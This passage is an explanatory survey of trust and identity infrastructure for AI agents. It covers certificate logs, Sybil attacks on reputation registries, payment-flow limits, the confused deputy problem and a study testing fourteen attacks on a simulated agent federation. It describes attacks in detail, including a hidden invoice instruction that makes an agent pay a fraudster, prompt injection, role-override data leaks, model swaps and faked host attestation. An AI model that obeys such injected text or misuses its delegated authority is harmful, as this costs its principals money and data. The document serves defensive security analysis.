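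A consistency proof shows that the log hasn't removed or changed old entries. Suppose the reader saved the tree head AB when the log contained only A and B. The log now sends CD, and the reader combines it with the saved AB. If the log had deleted A, the result wouldn't match the new tree head.

None of this prevents a CA from issuing a false certificate. If the same rules applied to agents, Harbour CA's certificate for agent 17 would get its timestamps immediately but could take up to a day to appear publicly, and by then the truck would already have reached the attacker's warehouse.

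Someone also has to check the public logs for unauthorized certificates. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission since February 2024. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders because its monitoring didn't properly cover certificates for numerical addresses. Fina said it had issued them during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's software accepted Fina's certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

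### When a log hides a certificate

A dishonest log can hide a false certificate in two ways. In an omission attack, it signs a timestamp for the certificate but never publishes the entry. In a partition attack, it shows different trees to different readers. For example, it could show the freight company a tree with the false certificate and show the retailer's monitor a tree without it. Each tree can pass every consistency proof, so the two readers have to compare tree heads to detect the attack.

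Browsers don't normally ask logs for inclusion proofs, because this would take time and tell the logs which sites people visit. Chrome instead lets users opt in to auditing, which sends a random selection of the certificates and timestamps they encounter to a monitor run by Google. The monitor checks whether the logs have published the certificates. If Chrome audits each use of a false certificate with probability q, the chance of catching it in m uses is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

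Suppose, again for illustration, that q is one in 10,000. Auditing would almost certainly catch an attack on as many users as the one in Iran. But an attacker who used a false certificate twenty times against one freight company would have a 0.2% chance of being caught.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examines whether these systems can identify everyone whose misconduct caused a false certificate, and nobody else. Treitz and a co-author described the systems in a formal language and analyzed them with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on security protocols and proves when none exist. Their model allows for dishonest CAs, logs and monitors, but assumes that nobody can break the cryptography and that the monitor has learned from the domain owner which certificates are genuine.

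| System | Who must be honest to identify the responsible CA | Can it identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| Readers share tree heads with the monitor | The monitor and the logs | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| Readers send certificates to the monitor, as in Chrome | The monitor | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| The same, with signed receipts from the monitor | None of them | Yes |

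Sharing tree heads can reveal that a log has shown conflicting trees. But the monitor doesn't have the hidden certificate, so it can't tell whether a CA did anything wrong. A dishonest log could cause a false alarm by hiding a valid certificate. Sending the monitor the certificate solves this problem but reveals which site the user visited.

Even then, a dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and do nothing. If the monitor had to sign a receipt for each certificate, the domain owner could later prove which ones it had received. Treitz adds receipts to show that this is possible, but hasn't developed them into a practical system.

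The analysis also divides blame between a root CA and its intermediates. Root CAs must list the intermediates they certify in a public database. An intermediate that issues a false certificate is responsible for it if the intermediate is listed. Otherwise the root is responsible, because it certified the intermediate without disclosing it.

Most browsers still depend on honest log operators. They accept timestamps from seven or eight operators and require two for each certificate. An attacker can choose which two to approach, so any two dishonest operators are enough to hide a certificate. Google runs some of the logs and, as Treitz points out, in effect decides which logs count, even for other browsers, because a website needs one certificate that works in all of them.

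### Logs for agent certificates

The existing logs cover web certificates, so an agent's certificate from a private CA doesn't have to appear in them. In the APKI draft, Sharif proposes separate Agent Transparency Logs, run by organisations independent of the CAs. A CA would have to submit each agent's certificate to at least one log before issuing it, and relying parties would reject certificates without a log's signed timestamp. For sensitive work, they should require timestamps from two logs.

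The retailer could then look for agents registered under its name that it hadn't approved. Monitors could also look for domains that resemble the retailer's and for sudden mass registrations by an unknown CA.

Short certificate lifetimes make it harder to catch a false certificate before it expires. If an agent log took up to 24 hours to publish an entry, as web logs may, an attacker could use a one-hour certificate that expired up to 23 hours before it appeared in the log. Sharif recommends that logs sign a new tree head every 60 seconds, which would help if they also added new certificates that quickly. A monitor would then have to recognise the false certificate and alert relying parties within the hour.

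The logs would also be large. Sharif's agents renew their one-hour certificates every 30 minutes, so each agent gets 48 a day. A million agents would produce 48 million entries a day, comparable to the tens of millions of certificates now issued daily for the entire web. No person could review them all, but the retailer's software could compare the log with its own list of requests, much as DigiNotar's test did when it was working.

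Public logs would also let competitors see how many agents the retailer runs and what those agents are allowed to do. Sharif recommends neutral names for agents, but their permissions and trust scores would still be public.

The independence of the logs matters because Treitz showed that Certificate Transparency alone can't identify the responsible CA when a log is dishonest. If one company ran both the registration authority and the log in the Agent Name Service, it could deliberately register a false agent and hide the entry from the retailer's monitor.

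### A compromised root

Logs can expose a bad intermediate CA, and the root above it can then revoke its certificate. Sharif's draft does not cover theft of the root's own key because it assumes the root stays offline in secure hardware.

*OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), by Jinliang Xu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers this case. It describes the design of OpenAgenet, a registry for agents and their tools. Companies called registrars check new agents, and a single Root decides which registrations to accept and signs the accepted records. A committee chooses the registrars and publishes its decisions on a blockchain. A registrar needs both the committee's current approval and a credential from the Root.

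A thief with only the Root's key could sign a credential for a fake registrar, but a relying party that also checked the committee's decisions should refuse it. The thief could still sign an acceptance record for a false agent 17. Xu acknowledges that ordinary signature checks can't detect this, because relying parties have agreed to accept whatever the Root signs. Signature checks also can't detect the problem if someone gains control of the committee and approves dishonest registrars. Xu recommends protected keys, audit logs and recovery procedures, and leaves checks by independent Roots to a future version.

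Recovering from the theft of a root key is slow because every relying party has to replace its trust anchor. The operator can't announce the new key in a message signed with the old one, since the thief could sign a similar message announcing his own key. It has to use another channel, such as a software update signed with a different key. It also has to recheck every organisation before certifying that organisation's CA under the new root, in case the thief added organisations of his own.

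If relying parties drop the old root before the organisations have new certificates, all the honest agents stop working. If they accept both roots, the thief can keep forging agents until the change is over. A relying party that misses the update may go on accepting the forgeries for years.

### Separate roots

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, avoids a shared root by making every organisation the root for its own agents. Each organisation publishes its public keys on its own website. Agent 17's name would begin with agent://lampshop.example, and the freight company would check the agent's credential only against the retailer's keys. As with a constrained CA, a thief with the retailer's private key could forge credentials only for the retailer's agents. This puts the retailer in the 0.1% case above, even if the freight company accepts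 a hundred other roots.

To recover, the retailer would publish a new key and add the stolen one to a list of revoked keys on its website. Relying parties are supposed to check the list before they accept a credential. Rodriguez also says that expiry dates limit the damage, but the thief chooses the dates on the credentials he forges. The thief can keep forging them until relying parties stop accepting the key, and the key in Rodriguez's example is valid for a year.

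The separation also depends on the web's CAs. The freight company downloads the retailer's keys over an ordinary secure connection, so Harbour CA's attacker could issue himself a web certificate for lampshop.example. If he could also redirect the freight company's traffic, as the attacker in Iran did with Google's, he could supply his own key. Saved copies of the real keys might not prevent this, because Rodriguez's design downloads the keys again whenever a signature doesn't match. The attacker could trigger a new download by presenting a credential signed with his own key.

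His web certificate would at least have to appear in the public logs, where the retailer might find it. Two companies that already do business can also exchange keys in advance and refuse automatic replacements, but that doesn't help a freight company hearing from the retailer for the first time.

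## What happens when endorsers in a peer network are compromised or dishonest?

A peer network has no root key to steal, but attackers can still get false endorsements in three ways. They can hack an endorser that others already trust. They can persuade real endorsers to collude in exchange for money or endorsements. Or they can create fake endorsers, which is called a Sybil attack.

### One network under each attack

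In the earlier EigenTrust example, the retailer, the packaging firm and the broker had one agent each, and the designers trusted only the packaging firm at the start. Under each attack, the scores settle as follows:

| Case | Retailer | Packaging firm | Broker | Attacker's agents, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.353 | 0.412 | 0.235 | None exist |
| A hacker makes the packaging firm rate only his agent, which rates it back | 0 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.444 |
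| The retailer and the broker agree to rate only each other | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | None exist |
| 1,000 invented agents rate only one another | 0.353 | 0.412 | 0.235 | 0 |
| The same, after one of them does two good deals with the broker | 0.192 | 0.315 | 0.164 | 0.329 |

The hack does the most damage. All trust in this network starts at the packaging firm, so when the firm stops rating the retailer and the broker, both their scores fall to zero even though neither did anything wrong. Collusion does less damage, but it still raises the pair's combined share from 0.588 to 0.8 and halves the packaging firm's score.

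The invented agents gain no trust by rating one another, but two good deals with the broker give them almost a third of the network's trust, more than any honest firm has. They keep whatever trust reaches them because they never rate anyone outside their group. Their total would be the same whether there were two of them or a thousand.

### An endorser that everyone relies on

A widely trusted endorser has much of a certificate authority's power. In the GnuPG example, the freight company trusted the broker fully, so the broker's signature alone made a key valid. A thief who steals the broker's private key can create a key in agent 17's name and sign it as the broker. The freight company's software will accept the forged key, and so will the software of every other firm that trusts the broker fully, which could be 400 of the 1,000 firms at a port.

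The other 600 are safe from this thief, which is better than on the web, where nearly every browser accepts the same CAs. But a public CA has to submit to audits and normally keeps its signing keys in special hardware, while a customs broker might keep its key on an office computer. Lampshop CA could certify only names at lampshop.example, but the freight company hasn't limited which names the broker can certify, so the thief can also sign a key in a bank's name.

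This concentration develops without anyone planning it, because each firm has good reason to trust a broker known for checking keys carefully. Together, their choices make that broker the most valuable target in the port.

Endorsers can produce the same false key by colluding, without a theft. The freight company trusts the packaging firm, the insurer and the warehouse marginally, so it treats any key that all three sign as valid. Replacing their keys won't help, because they would sign the false key again with the new ones. Each can also claim that the fraudster fooled it, and a signature looks the same whether the signer took a bribe or made a mistake.

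### Douceur's argument

John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the third attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He considered participants who know each other only through messages, with no central authority to check who they are. Each has limited computing power, though an attacker may have more than most. The participants must work out whether two names belong to different parties.

One way to limit how many names an attacker can use is to give every name a task that keeps an ordinary computer busy for the whole test. An attacker whose machine is 50 times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can still pass as 50 parties. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker's machine could complete the tests one after another for any number of names.

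The other way is to accept any name that enough accepted names vouch for. Suppose the requirement is three. An attacker with three accepted names can have them vouch for as many others as he likes. He can also start with none if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest participants, he can introduce a different name to each group of three and get 100 names accepted using one ordinary computer.

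Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing. Those assumptions fit agents poorly because anyone can rent more computers for an hour and new agents join all the time.

His argument is about how many names an attacker can get accepted, so it defeats any rule that counts names, such as accepting agents with twenty endorsements. Charging for names helps only a little. At a dollar each, twenty endorsers cost $20, which is little to pay for $4,900 worth of lamps, and honest sole traders would have to pay the fee too. The alternative is a rule under which extra names give an attacker no advantage.

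### Limiting links instead of names

Flow methods like Advogato's do this by giving every endorsement a capacity. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 false identities, and honest participants have extended only two links to them, each with a capacity of three units:

```
Freight company ---> Insurer ---3---> Fake 1 ---1,000---> 499 more fakes
       |
       +-----------> Broker ----3---> Fake 2 ---1,000---> 499 more fakes
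```

Any trust that reaches a fake has to pass through one of those two links, so:

trust reaching all the fakes ≤ 3 + 3 = 6 units

The limit stays at six even if the attacker adds another million identities or raises the capacities between his fakes from 1,000 to a billion. On Advogato, each accepted member used up one unit, so at most six fakes could get in.

The limit depends on how carefully honest participants choose whom to endorse. If the attacker properly fills small orders for 50 more firms, and each extends him a link of three units, the limit rises to 156. Agents could make this easier for him if their owners have set them to endorse every supplier that delivers on time. He might also use prompt injection to trick an agent into endorsing him.

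A hacked or bribed endorser weakens the limit in another way, because honest firms' links to it become links to the attacker. If 40 honest firms have each extended three units to the broker and a hacker takes it over, the limit, including the insurer's link, rises to 40 × 3 + 3 = 123 units.

This protection limits honest newcomers too. A thousand new traders whose only connections are one link from the insurer and one from the broker would also get six units between them, because the calculation uses only the links and their part of the network has the same shape as the attacker's.

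### What the ERC-8004 measurements found

ERC-8004's public review registry has no such limit, and two groups have measured the results. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from each registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They chose the chains with the most activity, so the data don't cover smaller ones.

To find suspected Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced the first payment into each reviewer's account, across all three chains, and flagged reviewers with a common source. A new blockchain account normally needs money to pay fees, and someone who creates a hundred accounts often funds them all from one place. A common source is evidence of a campaign but not proof, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange may also receive their first money from the same account. The method can also miss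 an attacker who funds each account from a different source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Of these, left with no reviews after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

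A freight company looking up an agent on Base would have had little evidence to judge it by, even if the method wrongly flagged many honest reviewers. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

The suspicious reviews raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones typically lowered the average score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues also found accounts that went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and tags, which looks more like automated filling than attacks on particular competitors.

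The costs in the table are so low because the median agent needs only one top rating to reach an average of 90. If an agent has n reviews averaging m out of 100, the number of extra 100s it needs is:

k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

Four dishonest reviews, which would cost about a cent on Base, could distort the score of an agent with four honest reviews averaging 80. The registry also accepts scores outside the range 0 to 100, so a single review can do much more damage to a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about minus 155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but four honest reviews would still offer little protection against someone who buys four more.

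Whether the attack pays depends on what a good score is worth. On Base, the median agent's wallet had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace, 259 times the cost of the manipulation. The study doesn't establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

Shen and colleagues separately counted 505,567 calls to submit feedback, made by 21,872 addresses across 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 entries, an average of 274 each. On Gnosis, a single address had written every entry. They didn't trace who funded the reviewers, so the percentages from the May study can't be applied to this larger total.

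They argue that a registry with so few writers gives no more assurance than an empty one. That may be too harsh, because one honest monitoring service could write thousands of accurate entries about which agents are online. But a freight company that relied on those entries would be trusting that one service, much as it might trust a CA, and would need to know who runs it.

Shen and colleagues also found two ways of inflating the number of registered agents. On BNB Chain and Monad, addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which suggests that people were creating throwaway accounts in the hope of getting free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting each address to one agent would stop the bulk registration seen on Avalanche but not the use of throwaway accounts.

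### AgentValve's limit on payments

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply a flow limit to money instead of reputation. In their design, each link is an amount that one agent is prepared to risk on another, and a program on the blockchain refuses any payment that the links can't support. Suppose each unit in the diagram is worth 100 dollars, so that honest participants have extended 600 dollars of trust to the attacker's side:

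1. A buyer orders $400 worth of goods from one of the fakes. The program finds a route with enough capacity, sends the payment and reserves 400 dollars along the route.
2. Until the buyer reports how the deal went, only 200 dollars are available for everyone else's payments to the attacker's side.
3. If the buyer reports fraud, the program deletes the reserved capacity for good. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases it and adds a new link of 400 dollars from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer says nothing before the deadline, the program releases it and adds nothing.

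The attacker therefore can't have more than 600 dollars of honest buyers' money at risk at any one time, however many identities he has. Zhang and colleagues say this limit applies to the risk at a given moment, not to total losses, so he can take more over a longer period. If he delivers the first order properly, the buyer's new link raises the limit to 1,000 dollars. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the same 400 dollars of capacity becomes available for the next fraud.

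Tests of AgentValve used artificial networks and a network of 1,055 participants derived from real Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 simulated false identities added. The amount at risk stayed at the limit throughout. Under two simple rules, one that counted good reviews and one that added up reported sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities. Since the limit follows from a proof, these results mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

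The tests are more informative about honest users. In the Ethereum network, 44% of sampled payments were impossible because the links between the two parties were too small, and limits on the length and number of routes blocked some of the rest. With the loosest limits in the main comparison, half of all payments went through. Nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits in the artificial networks, which had more and larger links, so the problem might shrink as a market grows.

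A new seller can buy its first link from a "trust root", a participant that the system treats as honest from the start. A 100-dollar link costs a non-refundable 100 dollars. This fee makes fake sellers expensive to create, but an honest seller would also have to pay 100 dollars before receiving a first order for that amount.

Trust roots bring back the problem of the central endorser. A new buyer can make its first payment through a root without having extended any link to it, and the proof assumes every root is honest. A hacker who took over a root could pay his own agents through it and report himself satisfied each time, which would enlarge the root's links to them. New buyers who relied on that root would have no real limit on their losses.

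Zhang and colleagues report on their own system, and one of them also works for Mysten Labs, a blockchain company. They estimate that approving a common payment would cost 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is acceptable for a shipment of lamps but too much for the tiny payments agents often make to each other.

### Anduin's test on real payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied those tiny payments in *Anduin*. They collected records of 66 million payments that agents made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments used x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it. The median payment was one cent, and the total was 6.1 million dollars.

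Anduin recommends services using only these payment records. Suppose the freight company's agent already pays a map service. Anduin finds the map service's other customers and looks at what else they pay for. Online shops use a similar method called collaborative filtering. The version the researchers compared against Anduin only counts customers, so an attacker can create ten fake customers, have each pay the map service a cent, and then have them all "buy" from his own service. Those purchases move money between his own accounts, so he loses only the fees on them.

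In Anduin, the trust that reaches a service can't exceed what its customers have paid to services the buyer already uses. If an attacker wants his service to have a rating of ten dollars, his fake customers have to pay those services at least ten dollars in total, however many fake customers there are.

The study tested this on 813 buyers who later tried an established service they hadn't used before. It ranked the services using 90 days of earlier payments and checked how high each buyer's choice ranked. It then simulated an attacker and calculated the least he would have to spend to promote his own service.

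| | Collaborative filtering | Anduin's best version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking the buyer's choice above a random alternative | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Buyer's choice ranked first | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 | $50 | $554 |
| Cost of first place for the biggest buyer alone | $1.86 | $291 |

The loss of accuracy is small, and first place for everyone costs 23 times as much. The absolute sums are still modest. The biggest buyer had spent 12,612 dollars in 90 days, so 291 dollars could be a good investment for a fraudster, who would also receive the maps he paid for.

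"Accuracy" here means predicting what buyers would choose, and it doesn't measure whether they were happy with it. The 813 buyers were also a small, unusually active group out of 136,646. Most of the others made no further payments in the following month, so the test can't measure what they would have wanted.

The security proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already pays, so it doesn't cover a hacked map service. It also treats any payment from an honest customer as a sign of good service, so an attacker could run a decent service for a few months, collect real customers, and start cheating once Anduin recommends it widely. Honest new services have no rating until a customer with the right connections happens to find them.

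Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle benefits if agents trust this market. The payment records are real but the attackers are simulated, and nobody has yet reported how Anduin performs against real attackers.

### Flooding an honest participant with endorsements

An attacker can also use endorsements to make an honest participant's records unusable. The junk signatures that could freeze GnuPG in 2019 did this without making any false key valid, since nobody trusted the signers.

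PGP's design made it easy to flood a key with signatures. Anyone could sign anyone else's key and upload the result to the public key servers without the owner's consent. The servers were designed to copy new signatures to one another and never delete anything, so that no government could force an operator to remove or replace a key. Robert Hansen, one of the two developers whose keys were flooded, wrote that the servers could handle about 150,000 signatures on a single key, far more than GnuPG could. He advised people at high risk to stop using the servers, but anyone who did also stopped receiving revocations from them.

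A newer server, keys.openpgp.org, avoids the problem by leaving out other people's signatures and publishing an email address only after its owner has confirmed it. However, this means the server doesn't spread endorsements, and users depend on its operator.

ERC-8004 has some of the same features. Strangers can review an agent without its consent, and the registry never deletes a review. Posting 50,000 junk reviews of agent 17 would cost about $135 at the median fee on Base in the May study. Software that downloads every review before deciding might slow down or fail. The freight company can avoid this by reading only reviews from addresses it already trusts, which also excludes most invented reviewers.

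AgentValve is vulnerable to a different attack, on availability. A malicious buyer can send a payment along a route through several honest firms and then falsely report fraud, which deletes capacity from every link on the route. If routes can have up to six links, each dollar he pays to honest sellers lets him destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest participants, and he may get the dollar refunded. He can also block honest buyers from using a route by reserving it, saying nothing until the deadline, and reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to future work.

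### Repair without anyone in charge

When DigiNotar failed, a few browser makers could protect most of the world's users with a software update, but nobody can do that for a peer network. Suppose again that a thief has stolen the broker's key and signed a false key for agent 17.

Someone first has to notice the compromise. If endorsements are public, as in ERC-8004, a broker whose signing key was stolen can watch for endorsements it didn't make. With PGP, the thief can sign his own key with the stolen one and send it only to a freight company, and the broker may not learn of the forged endorsement until the company asks about an unpaid bill.

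The broker can then revoke its key, if it still has a copy or prepared a revocation in advance. This cancels the false endorsement along with every honest one, so the broker has to check and sign all its partners' keys again. On a blockchain, the broker can't revoke the key to an ordinary account, and the thief can do anything the broker can, including withdrawing the broker's honest reviews. The broker can only open a new account and try to convince people that it is genuine.

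Each relying party then has to act for itself. When the freight company stops trusting the broker, it also loses the printer, whose key was valid only because the broker had signed it. If 400 firms rely on the broker and 90% of them hear about the theft, the thief can still target the other 40. A rival could also falsely announce that the broker's key had been stolen. A firm can avoid losing good partners over false rumours by waiting for proof, but the thief may deceive it in the meantime.

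AgentValve automates part of the response to fraud. Each fraud report removes capacity from the links that led to the fraudster, so those links eventually run out of capacity without anyone deciding to remove the fraudster. But each report removes only as much capacity as the victim has just lost, and the mechanism depends on victims reporting in time.

To limit the damage in advance, Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 use median scores, cap the influence of each reviewer and of each group with a common funder, and require evidence of a real transaction. They also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed the review. The evidence requirement offers limited protection, because an attacker can pay his own agent and keep the money. The deposit requires someone to judge disputes.

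Most companies will probably leave this work to others and use a website's filtered ratings or someone else's list of suspicious reviewers, as email providers use shared lists of spammers. A shared list makes repair much faster because its publisher can cut off the broker's stolen key for all subscribers at once. But a hacker who takes over the list can remove his own agents from it and add the retailer's.

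## What do valid credentials fail to stop?

An attacker can get an agent with genuine authority to use that authority for him, without forging a certificate or endorsement. This is the confused deputy problem, named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which was about a program unrelated to AI.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's example comes from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system let it write to any file there. It could also write debugging notes to a file the user chose.

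Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system's check passed and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The obvious fixes were poor. Blocking the compiler from writing users' notes in that directory would also block people with a legitimate reason to put them there. A list of sensitive files would need updating for every new file. The programmers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

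Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. Since the user had no capability for the billing file, he couldn't have told the compiler to write there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, so using them is more than a new way of writing down the same permissions.

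### A signed invoice

Suppose agent 17 buys $60 worth of pallets from a small firm that a fraudster has properly registered. The firm's invoice includes a note, in white text on a white background, that $4,900 in duty is owed on shipment 881, with an account to pay it into. Agent 17 reads the note with the rest of the invoice and pays the $4,900.

The retailer loses 4,900 dollars even though nothing is forged. The pallet firm's certificate and its signature on the invoice are genuine. The bank checks the payment order and finds that agent 17's certificate is valid, that the manager's grant covers duty of up to 5,000 dollars until Friday, and that agent 17's key signed the order.

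| | The compiler | Agent 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who misleads it | A user | The pallet firm |
| What he supplies | The name of a file | An amount and a bank account |
| Whose authority it uses | Its own permission to write in its directory | The retailer's permission to pay duty |
| What is lost | The billing records | 4,900 dollars |

A payment token in Hardy's style would authorize agent 17 to pay the customs office's account up to 900 dollars for shipment 881. The note might still fool the agent, but the agent would have no authority to pay the fraudster's account. Macaroons and Biscuits can carry a restriction like this. Before agent 17 opens the invoice, the retailer has to take the account number from a source the fraudster can't edit.

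This remedy works less well for agents than for compilers. The compiler's code specified which file to use for each purpose, whereas a language model chooses each time based on what it has just read, some of which the attacker may have written. If agent 17 has one token for paying duty and another for paying the packaging firm, an invoice could lead it to use the second to pay for boxes that never arrived.

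### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

In the preprint *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested which attacks credentials stop and which they don't, using a system they built at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona. They simulated eight organisations, each with its own CA and five agents modelled on university offices, including admissions, financial aid and the registrar. There is no root above the eight CAs. Each organisation accepts the other organisations' CAs, but accepts each CA only for its own organisation's agents.

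The researchers began with no checks and added four layers one at a time:

| Layer | What it checks | Attacks stopped so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 43% |
| Identity | The agent's key signed the request | 49% |
| Trust | A member CA certified this agent for its own organisation, the certificate is in date, and nobody has revoked the agent or its organisation | 61% |
| Attestation | The agent is running its approved model, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | 76% |
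| Policy | Each database read or write obeys three fixed rules | 84% |

The three policy rules forbid changing another organisation's records, processing a transaction twice, and reading more than one record at a time from the financial aid office. A fifth layer keeps a signed log but does not block anything.

The researchers tried each of 14 attacks 75 times, with each of five wordings tested three times on each of five language models. Five models voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

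| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four layers | Layer meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| An impostor uses a certificate that no member CA signed | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| An agent uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| A CA vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
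| A compromised partner organisation sends harmful content | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Somebody swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Somebody replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Somebody rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| An old transaction is sent again | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Another organisation orders a change to records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
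| An insider asks for a bulk export | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| An agent is told to ignore its role and leak data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Collusion | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |

Even with no checks, the models often refused a request because it looked harmful. Some results moved by 10 to 25 points when no relevant check had changed, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The apparent fall for the insider and rise for the leaking agent are within that range.

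Agents completed 91% of honest tasks without the checks and 92% with them. The checks added only about 174 microseconds to a request with one tool call.

### Bad issuers and bad instructions

The name constraint stopped every attempt by a CA to vouch for another organisation's agent. The models refused 75% of these attempts without it, but a retailer would rather not rely on a model to detect them. A name constraint can't stop someone with a stolen CA key from certifying false agents for the CA's own organisation, and the 14 attacks don't include this case.

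For the compromised partner, the trust layer raised the share stopped from 37% to 93%, and the remaining 7% came mostly from trials in which no judge gave a verdict. But the layer refuses an organisation only after someone has marked it as revoked. Until then, the partner's certificates are valid and its messages get through. The experiment therefore leaves out the time it takes to notice the compromise, which in DigiNotar's case was more than a week for the company and seven weeks for Google's users in Iran.

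The four layers barely changed how often prompt injection succeeded, because none of them is designed to detect it. In this test, a student's advising notes contained a hidden instruction to output a phrase chosen by the attacker. The agent still had the right key, certificate, model and system prompt when it obeyed. Two of the five models never resisted and another resisted 93% of the time, so changing the model made far more difference than adding all four layers.

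In the collusion attack, one request combined a student's financial aid data with grades from the registrar to build a profile. An honest adviser might need the same two records, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block the adviser. ATI therefore allows both requests and flags them for human review.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026, preprint) describes both problems more generally. In its model of an agent system, a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, and actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination.

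### How far to trust the 84%

The 84% is an average over 14 attacks that the system's designers chose, most of which their checks were built to stop. If prompt injection made up half of all attacks and the other 13 shared the rest equally, the same results would average about 69%.

All eight organisations ran inside one program, and the attacks used only two of them. The software checked the sender's certificate once, where the request entered, and no signature crossed a real network. The CA's signature didn't cover the certificates' expiry dates, so an attacker who could edit a certificate might have postponed its expiry. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and say a full deployment would sign the date.

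The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two with only seven or eight billion parameters. These are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks, which would shrink the difference between 43% and 84%. The results for the model swap and the missing key should change less, since ordinary code makes those decisions.

Four of the five judges were also models under test, so a model could grade its own work. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but similar models may make similar mistakes. Some early trials may have been scored on empty replies after a model failed to answer.

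For three attacks (the expired certificate, the CA vouching for another organisation's agent, and the rewritten system prompt), the researchers ran only the version with no checks and the version with the decisive layer. They inferred the remaining values from the code. These inferred values don't explain the improvement, because the result for the other 11 attacks alone rose from 40% to 80%.

### Checking what the agent is running

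Attestation gives the freight company evidence about the software behind a key. Without it, someone at the retailer could replace agent 17's model and keep its certificate. In the model-swap test, the replacement (GPT-3.5-Turbo) did the job it was given, so other models had nothing suspicious to refuse. Only attestation stopped the swap.

ATI's published software is meant to work like this between companies:

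1. The retailer's CA writes agent 17's approved model, list of tools and a digest of its system prompt into the agent's identity token.
2. With every request, the computer that runs agent 17, called the host, sends a signed report of what the agent is running now.
3. The freight company compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ.

Zhou's certificate, described earlier, covers only the agent's tools. Nguyen and Husain say their software lets a receiving organisation check the caller's model and prompt, which none of the open-source tools they examined does. They didn't test this exchange of reports in their experiment, where the software compared an agent with its approved settings inside the same program. The software recognised the approved tool by its module and function names, so a tool with altered code under the same names would presumably have passed.

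The bigger problem is that the host reports on itself. A hacker who controls it can run any model and sign a report that lists the approved one. The signature will be valid and the values will match. Special hardware can make this harder by measuring the software and signing the result with a key that the host's operator can't extract, but ATI doesn't include such hardware. If agent 17 gets its model from a cloud provider, the retailer's hardware could at best show which model the agent asked for, so the freight company would need evidence from the provider too.

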